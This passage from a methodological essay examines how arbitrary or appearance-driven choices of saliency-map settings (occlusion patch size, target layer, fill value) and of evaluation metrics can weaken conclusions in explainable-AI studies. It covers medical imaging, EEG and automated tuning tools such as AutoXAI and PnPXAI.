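In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) made two choices based on appearance. They trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists can't do. They then used feature visualisation, which alters an image until the network responds strongly to a label. They tried several combinations of settings and kept the values that gave "qualitatively more interpretable results". For the saliency maps, they used the last convolutional layer.

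They also used a different network for the explanations. Their main model was Inception-ResNet-v2, but they trained a VGG16 to make the maps because its simpler design gave more understandable pictures. The VGG16 performed worse, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on the two test sets, compared with 0.68 and 0.79 for the best version of the main model. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The maps therefore come from a different network than the one with the best results, and the two may rely on different features.

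Herzog, Brändli and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction*, preferred Grad-CAM to occlusion because it needs less computation and produces smoother, "more visually coherent" maps. The lower computation is a good reason, but the smoothness is a weaker one because some of it comes from interpolation.

Appearance matters to some extent, because nobody can use a map they can't read. But people tend to find a map readable when it highlights something they already recognise as important.

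### Compromises and unexplained numbers

For occlusion, Šarčević and Frid set a 50-sample window of one EEG channel to zero, then move the window by 25 samples. They call the window length a compromise because a longer window may hide where the relevant pattern is and a shorter one may not disturb the signal enough. This is true, but the same reasoning would also justify a window of 25 or 100 samples.

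The signal could have provided a more specific reason, as the mains cycle did for Chen and colleagues' voltage recordings. At 200 samples per second, the window lasts a quarter of a second. It covers two or three cycles of an alpha wave (about 8 to 13 cycles per second) but less than one cycle of a delta wave (below 4 cycles per second). A researcher interested in delta activity could therefore choose a longer window.

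Patterns over time were unstable in a preliminary analysis, so Šarčević and Frid averaged the scores over time to get one number per electrode. This also removes half of the compromise, because precise timing no longer affects the result. Covering a whole channel at once would suit a ranking of electrodes better, and another of their methods does something similar by shuffling each channel across recordings. They tested more than one baseline for Integrated Gradients but report occlusion results for only one window.

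Herzog and colleagues give no reason for their occlusion settings. Their brain scans are 128 by 128 by 28 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), and they use a patch of 18 by 18 by 4 with a spacing of 10 by 10 by 3. The patch spans about 14% of the scan in each direction, and the steps fit exactly, with 12 positions across, 12 down and 9 in depth. The team may have chosen the settings for these reasons. By the condition given earlier for overlapping patches, at least one patch is certain to fully cover any feature up to 9 voxels wide and 2 slices deep. Some patients have larger lesions, and no patch can fully hide a lesion more than 18 voxels wide.

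Unexplained settings can also affect research on whether explanations help people. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students solve visual puzzles by choosing the panel that completed a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either an occlusion heatmap or a text written by a language model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

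These figures combine heatmaps and texts. In a second experiment with 100 people, those who saw the AI's answer with a heatmap did not do significantly better than those who saw only the answer.

For the first experiment, the team made the heatmaps with a patch of 20 pixels, a spacing of 10 and a fill of zero. Several details could have made these maps harder to use:

- Zero normally means black in a greyscale image, and the puzzles consist of shapes, so the network may have treated the patch as an extra shape.
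- The maps show the size of the change in the score without its sign.
- The researchers "accumulated" the scores of overlapping patches. If they added them without dividing by the number of patches, a pixel in the middle of a panel would get four times the total of a corner pixel when every patch had the same effect.

None of this proves that a better heatmap would have helped. Heatmaps may be a poor fit for these puzzles, because marking a shape doesn't explain the rule that connects the panels. Cohen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the heatmaps they tested and warn that the smaller experiment may have missed real effects.

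### How one setting can weaken a conclusion

Researchers draw at least three kinds of conclusion from saliency maps, and an arbitrary setting affects each of them differently.

The simplest claim is about what a model used in one image. Delavari and colleagues show eight sample maps and conclude that the network attends mainly to the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. They made the maps with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map pixel by pixel. In images 299 pixels wide, a cell in VGG16's last convolutional layer is about 16 pixels wide, which is wider than most vessels, so the fine outlines in the maps must come from Guided Backpropagation.

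That matters because methods of this kind can highlight strong edges whether or not the network relies on them. Vessels and the rim of the optic disc are among the strongest edges in a retinal photograph. The network may well use the vessels, but plain Grad-CAM at the same layer could have shown only a broad area around them.

Claims that one saliency method is better than another depend on the layer where researchers apply them. In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) compared six methods on four networks, using implementations from the pytorch-grad-cam package. They used one fixed target layer near the end of each network and measured relevance mass accuracy with a slightly enlarged object outline. The table shows the scores for four of the methods, in per cent.

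| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/32 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 14.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 30.5 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| LayerCAM | 20.3 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 22.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 22.2 |

Raatikainen and Rahtu conclude that users should consider the network's architecture when they choose a method. The results in the ResNet50 column suggest that users should consider the layer too. XGrad-CAM replaces Grad-CAM's average of the gradients with one that gives more weight to cells with high activations. At the end of ResNet50, the gradients don't vary within a feature map, so the two averages are equal and the methods produce the same map. We therefore can't infer from their tie how they would compare at an earlier layer.

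LayerCAM's low score on ResNet50 is also partly due to the choice of layer. The gradients there are uniform across positions, so LayerCAM's position weights make no difference, and it differs from Grad-CAM only in ignoring the channels that count against the label. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, those channels can keep the "cat" map from spreading to the dog. The comparison also left out shallow layers, which LayerCAM is meant to handle.

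Agreement between methods can be misleading for a similar reason. Šarčević and Frid ranked the electrodes with each method and found the strongest agreement between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But Grad-CAM can't separate the electrodes in this network, so they supplemented it with Gradient × Input. The electrode ranking labelled "GradCAM" therefore seems to depend largely on Gradient × Input. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero is so similar to Gradient × Input that one would expect the two rankings to agree closely.

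Using identical settings for two models doesn't make a comparison between them fair, because the models may react differently to the same perturbation. Dai and colleagues report that agents trained with domain randomisation rely on fewer and more reliable visual cues when the camera image is their only input. The study's occlusion method replaces a disc of the frame with the same disc from an average of many frames. Agents trained with changing colours and textures have learned to ignore unusual surfaces, but the other agents have not. The other agents may therefore react to the disc itself, which would add hot spots to their maps even if both groups used the same cues.

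Herzog and colleagues compared two models that predict patients' independence three months after a stroke. The image-only model had an AUC of 0.714, and adding clinical data such as age raised it to 0.812. When the image-only model predicted a poor outcome, its maps highlighted the frontal lobes, whose appearance changes with age. The combined model's maps did not highlight these areas. The researchers infer that the image-only model had been estimating age from the scan, and that this became unnecessary once age was an input.

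This explanation is plausible, but their occlusion test measures the change in predicted probability, which also depends on the clinical data. Suppose covering a region lowers the raw score by 1 in both models. A probability of 0.5 would drop by 0.23, and one of 0.95 by 0.08. The region's effect would look about three times weaker in the second case, even though the part of the network that processes the scan responded identically.

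This effect weakens a patient's whole map, so it can't easily explain why only the frontal areas disappeared. It is more relevant to another of the study's findings, that Grad-CAM maps often showed little activation when clinical predictors were strong. Herzog and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied less on the image. But the gradient of a probability also shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1, which could produce the same faint maps. Repeating the analysis with raw scores instead of probabilities would help distinguish the two explanations.

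### Keeping the map that fits the story

A researcher who tries several settings and publishes one map also has more chances to find a map that highlights the expected region for reasons unrelated to the model, even if every setting was reasonable. If each setting had a 20% chance of producing such a map and the results were independent, the chance of getting at least one from five settings would be $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. Maps made with similar settings tend to resemble each other, so the real figure would usually be lower, but still above 20%. Readers who see only the chosen map cannot allow for this.

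Researchers can end up choosing settings that produce the maps they expect without acting dishonestly. When a map highlights a corner of the scan instead of the tumour, the researcher suspects the patch size, changes it and looks again. The researcher stops once the map highlights the tumour, so expected maps get less scrutiny than unexpected ones.

Choosing a layer because its map looks right can hide the faults that saliency maps are supposed to reveal. If Selvaraju and colleagues had adjusted the layer until their map of a doctor showed a stethoscope instead of a face, they might have missed the gender bias in their training images.

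Dai and colleagues' work shows how difficult it can be to choose a fill. They started with the blurred disc of Greydanus and colleagues, but some agents mistook the blurred spot for the target. They decided that this was a failing of the explanation method and not necessarily of the agent, and switched to the average image. That seems reasonable, since the map was meant to show what the agent uses in ordinary frames, which contain no blurred discs. But an agent that mistakes a blur for its target has a weakness that could matter on a real robot with a dirty lens, and the new fill makes that weakness harder to see.

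This change is easier to defend because Dai and colleagues reported it, explained why they made it, and printed maps from before and after. They also compared the maps with tests of how well the agents performed, and warned that impressions from maps don't always match quantitative measures. If a paper gives only the final settings, readers can't tell how many combinations the researchers tried.

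An automatic score would take the decision away from the researcher's eye, but the researcher still has to choose the score.

### When a simple reason is enough

The conventional target, the last convolutional layer, may not be the best one for a given network, but a researcher who commits to it before seeing any maps can't pick the layer that gives the most convenient result. If Miró-Nicolau and colleagues followed this convention, they didn't search for a layer whose maps radiologists would distrust, though their findings have other problems. Following the convention also makes studies easier to compare.

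The convention of using the last layer protects only against selective choice. If that layer is too coarse for thin vessels or small lesions, every study that follows the convention has the same limitation, and agreement among those studies doesn't correct it. The convention also leaves some room for choice in transformers. Raatikainen and Rahtu used the first normalisation layer in the last block, before the attention step. Another researcher could use the second normalisation layer and also describe it as part of the last block.

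A scale taken from the subject matter can also keep the setting independent of how the map turns out, and it gives a better reason for the choice. Chen and colleagues could have chosen one mains cycle before training a network, and anyone who knows the signal can check whether that choice makes sense. Such a scale doesn't guarantee the best map.

Exploratory studies need less justification for their settings, provided that they test their ideas with something other than the map. Delavari and colleagues used their maps only to suggest how male and female retinas might differ. They turned these ideas into 14 measurements, such as the brightness around the optic disc and the number of vessel branches, and tested them on 100 photographs that they had not used for the network. Nine differed significantly between the sexes. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for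 multiple comparisons, and report that five remained significant, including a darker area around the optic disc and more vessel branches in men.

The researchers chose their visualisation settings by eye, but that hardly matters here. If a misleading picture had suggested a difference that doesn't exist, the new photographs would probably have revealed the mistake. A misleading picture could also have led the researchers to overlook a real difference, which the later tests couldn't correct. However, the tests confirm something about retinas, not about the network. To show that the network relies on vessel branches, the researchers would have to change the branches in a photograph and see whether the network's prediction changes.

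## Choosing settings with an automatic score

The user defines a score for explanations, and a program makes maps with many settings and keeps the setting that scores best. Huber and colleagues wrote such a program for their Atari agents. The software packages AutoXAI and PnPXAI run the same kind of search on models that users supply.

### How AutoXAI and PnPXAI search

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, presented AutoXAI, the earlier of the two. The user tells the program which properties an explanation should have and how much each one matters. The program then tries settings by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to guess which settings are worth trying next. The total for a combination of settings $h$ is

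$$A(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} w_q\, s_q(h)$$

where $s_q(h)$ is the rescaled score for property $q$, $w_q$ is the weight the user gave that property, and $n$ is the number of properties.

In one test, a network predicted how diabetes would progress in 442 patients from ten measurements each. AutoXAI tuned LIME and Kernel SHAP, a similar method that estimates Shapley values. It scored explanations on robustness (how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly), fidelity (how well it predicts changes in the output) and compactness (how few measurements it includes). The weights were 1, 2 and 0.5 respectively, and the search ran for 25 rounds.

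The table shows three of the LIME results. The first total is the published one. The other two come from the same formula and scores, with a smaller weight for compactness.

| Measurements mentioned | Robustness | Fidelity | Compactness | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 0.25 | Total, weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 | 0.910 | 0.798 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 | 0.957 | 0.895 |
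| 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.939 |

The highest-scoring explanation mentions one, three or five measurements, depending on a weight that has no reference value. A new search with different weights might also have found other settings. Cugny and colleagues want the physician to look at explanations of several lengths instead of leaving the decision entirely to the total score. They warn that a very short explanation can hide a bias in the model.

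PnPXAI, which Kim and colleagues published in 2025, covers images, text and time series as well as tables. It works in stages:

1. A detector traces the network's structure.
2. A recommender looks up which explanation methods suit that structure and type of data. For a ResNet-50 that answers questions about images, it suggests nine methods, and Grad-CAM isn't one of them.
3. An explainer makes the maps.
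4. An evaluator scores them for correctness (faithfulness to the model), continuity (similar inputs get similar maps) and compactness.
5. An optimiser repeats the previous two stages for every combination in a grid of settings and keeps the best.

By default, PnPXAI chooses settings by correctness alone, measured with a score called ABPC, which probably stands for the area between perturbation curves. If so, the program deletes pixels once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and a good map leaves a wide gap between the two output curves. The paper gives no formula, and the reference it cites for ABPC has a title about demographic parity, a measure of fairness. The paper also doesn't list the values in the grid, so readers can't tell whether the program tunes Grad-CAM's target layer. Occlusion isn't among the methods in the paper's table, so PnPXAI as described there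 doesn't help choose a patch size.

Kim and colleagues tested the tuning with 14 methods on the liver scans described earlier. After tuning for ABPC, most methods placed more of their heat inside the outline and ranked the pixels there higher. The paper shows these gains in a chart without giving numbers. The gains were largest for LIME and Kernel SHAP, which the researchers attribute to how the image was cut into segments.

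This is a better check than reporting ABPC again, because the outlines weren't used for tuning. But the outlines include healthy liver, so a map spread evenly over the whole liver would get a perfect mass accuracy score without distinguishing the tumour from healthy tissue. The researchers also don't say whether they tuned and tested on separate images.

In a second test, a network used 79 measurements to predict kidney injury in intensive care patients. LIME and Integrated Gradients had the highest ABPC scores and were also best at ranking known markers, such as creatinine, near the top. Kim and colleagues take the overlap with known markers as confirmation that the model is correct. But as with localisation scores, the comparison tests the explanations only if the model uses those markers.

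They also surveyed 31 developers and researchers, who rated their satisfaction with the tuning feature 3.94 out of 5. That was the lowest score among four features, but the highest was only 4.13. These ratings don't measure whether the tuned maps are more faithful.

### Whether tuning is possible without an agreed measure

Both programs tune settings automatically. This contradicts a literal reading of what Tětková and colleagues wrote a year before PnPXAI, that automatic tuning "is not possible for explanations" because no single metric measures how good an explanation is overall. For their grain images, Tětková and colleagues merge several scores into one ranking of methods, and someone could rank settings the same way.

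Their objection makes more sense if it is about what the winning setting means. On the grain images, the ranking of the methods depended on which score was used, much as the best target layer did for the engine model. A program can combine conflicting scores only if someone sets a weight for each.

Agreeing on one score wouldn't settle the matter either, because most scores have settings of their own. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the usual formula for infidelity, the opposite of the fidelity that AutoXAI maximises:

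$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the saliency map, $I$ is a random change to the input, and $I^{\top}\phi$ is the drop in output that the map predicts for that change. The formula averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual drops. The user's choice of which changes to draw largely determines which map scores best, because the map with the lowest infidelity for those changes follows from a least-squares calculation.

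In the twelve-pixel strip from the discussion of occlusion, the output falls from 1 to 0 only if pixels 5 and 6 are both covered. If each change removes a single pixel, the output never drops, and a blank map has an infidelity of 0. If each change removes both pixels, the blank map has an infidelity of 1, while a map with 0.5 on each of the two pixels has an infidelity of 0. An optimiser would therefore minimise infidelity correctly in both cases but produce contradictory maps.

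A search can show that one setting beat the others tried, by a stated score, on particular inputs. It can rule out a bad way of segmenting images for LIME, and another researcher can repeat it. But it can't show that the score measures faithfulness, or that no untested setting would have done better.

A setting tuned for faithfulness may have no advantage in faithfulness on new measurements. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports SmoothGrad with two noise levels, 0.15 labelled for localisation and 0.1 labelled for faithfulness. On one pixel-flipping score, a measure of faithfulness where lower is better, the 0.1 setting got 6.06 and the 0.15 setting got 6.05, with almost completely overlapping confidence intervals. The tuning may have used other images or another faithfulness score.

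*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises a different problem with using insertion scores as the target. A saliency map can score highly even if the network processes the partly restored photograph through a different internal computation from the one it uses for the complete photograph. Optimising the insertion score directly won't necessarily preserve that computation, because the score doesn't measure it.

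### Tuning the test instead of the map

A researcher can also leave the maps alone and change the settings of the evaluation. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treated this as an attack and measured how far it could get. They used a deletion test and varied three things:

- the number of pixels removed in each step (14, 28 or 56 for small images, and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet photographs)
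- the replacement (two kinds of random noise or a blurred copy)
- whether to normalise the maps first.

That makes 18 combinations, all based on common choices in the literature, so none of them would look suspicious in a paper.

Changing only the replacement reordered the methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With uniform noise, the input gradient scored best at 20.23, followed by Kernel SHAP at 23.94 and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) at 25.19. With blurring, LRP moved from last to first at 19.31, ahead of the input gradient at 22.96 and Kernel SHAP at 24.87.

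Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for the combination that most favoured each method over the other two. The table shows which method came first.

| Dataset | Ordinary settings | Settings favouring LRP | Settings favouring the input gradient | Settings favouring Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Input gradient | LRP | Input gradient | Input gradient |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Input gradient | Input gradient | Input gradient | Input gradient |
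| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | LRP | LRP | Input gradient | Kernel SHAP |
| ImageNet | Input gradient | Input gradient | Input gradient | Input gradient |

On the X-rays, a researcher could have made any of the three methods win by choosing the settings. But on clothing and ImageNet photographs, the input gradient won every time, although the ImageNet test used only 100 photographs.

The raw scores make the effect look larger than it is. When the researchers tuned the test for LRP alone, its score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86 (lower is better). An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the test takes 56, 28 or 14 steps, depending on the spacing. Some scores exceed 50, which suggests that the program summed the network's output over the steps instead of averaging it. If so, halving the number of steps roughly halves the score even when the curve keeps its shape. This affects all the methods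 about equally, so changes in the methods' ranking are better evidence than changes in their scores.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank as a remedy. They rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks, so that nobody can gain by picking one combination. Over all four datasets, LRP came first with 0.29, Kernel SHAP second with 0.31, and the input gradient, which had the most wins in the table, last with 0.41.

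Those averages need checking. For LRP on ImageNet, the paper gives an average of 0.26 and a standard deviation of zero. A standard deviation of zero means the method had the same rank under every combination, so its average would have to be 0, 0.33 or 0.67.

With averaging, someone still has to decide which combinations of settings to include, as Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge, and a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. An unsuitable fill, such as black on a black background, would count as much as a suitable one. The ranks also depend on which methods are compared, and each added setting requires more computation.

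The underlying weakness was already known in 2019, when *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues) tested the scores themselves on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, using one network with 86% accuracy. The paper compared four explanation methods with an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. In a deletion test, Gradient × Input did best when the fill was the average colour, but a version of SHAP did best when the fill was random colours.

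Deleting the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking of the methods and put the edge detector among the best. Tomsett and colleagues explain that the edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, which can be removed without much effect on the network. If ABPC is the gap between the results of these two deletion orders, PnPXAI's default score combines two tests that ranked the methods in opposite ways on this network.

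They also used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether a score ranks the methods the same way from one photograph to the next. Alpha is 1 if every photograph gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was more predictable. If settings behave as the methods did, the setting with the best average score over a dataset will often not be the best one for the scan a doctor is looking at.

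Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results, which come from one network and one dataset, show only that such scores can be unreliable. They recommend that researchers repeat the checks on their own models and data.

### Settings at which the map stops changing

Another approach looks for settings at which the map is stable, rather than scoring its correctness. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe how Graziani and colleagues (2021), working with images of tissue, adjusted a method's settings until its explanations converged, and so found the regions where the explanations are stable. This fits the ideal in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that an explanation should not depend on the settings used to make it.

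Convergence is the right criterion for some settings, because the map approaches a limit as the user adds computation. These settings include the number of samples in SmoothGrad, the number of masks in RISE, the number of steps in Integrated Gradients, and the spacing in occlusion. A user can keep doubling the number, or halving the spacing, until the map hardly changes.

The number of samples or steps needed for stable explanations may differ between models, so a number taken from another paper could be too low for a new network. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) checks for such differences by computing explanations with between 25 and 300 samples or steps and counting how many models have stable explanations at each value.

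Patch size has no such limit, because each size tests the effect of hiding a different amount of the image. Someone looking for a range of sizes where the map barely changes could have found one in the blank maps that Bansal and colleagues got for the large tennis ball, and concluded that the ball didn't matter. At the other extreme, a patch as large as the image has only one position, so every pixel gets the same score.

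A method that returned the same map for every input would pass any test of stability, because its map wouldn't change with the settings, noise in the photograph or even the network. Tomsett and colleagues point out that giving every pixel an equal score also satisfies several formal requirements proposed for explanations, such as continuity. A deletion test would expose the equal-score method, because all the pixels would be tied and their order arbitrary.

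A stability score therefore needs to be paired with a sensitivity score. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) measures stability and sensitivity separately and combines them, so that an explanation that never responds to the input can't score well. It also analyses how the setting $\gamma$ in LRP affects both. A high combined score shows that a map is stable and responds to the input, but not that it responds to what the network uses.

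### What to record

Suppose a researcher tunes occlusion for a chest X-ray network and settles on a patch of 16 pixels. A reader would first need to know the range of patch sizes tried, such as 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels, and the spacing and fill used with each, including any combinations the researcher dropped. If the best size had been 8 or 64, at the edge of the range, the researcher should have extended the search.

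The record should also include the name of the score and its settings. For a deletion test, the settings are the fill, the number of pixels removed per step, the order of removal and any normalisation. Running the test with a second fill takes little work and would reveal a reversal like the one on MNIST. The scores of a random map and an edge detector show how well a method can do without using the network.

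The researcher should choose the patch size on one set of X-rays and report the score on another. The best score among many settings is partly due to luck, and most of that advantage disappears on new images. Setting aside a few hundred images for a deletion test is usually easy. The share of images on which the chosen setting beat the default is worth reporting along with the average score.

Finally, the paper should print the maps at neighbouring settings, here patches of 8 and 32 pixels alongside the 16-pixel one. If all three maps highlight the same part of the lung, the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact patch size. If only the 16-pixel map highlights that part, readers should know this before they accept the conclusion. For Grad-CAM, the neighbours would be another layer in the same stage and the last layer of the stage before. A grid search already makes a map for every setting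 on its list, so adding a few to an appendix takes no extra computation.
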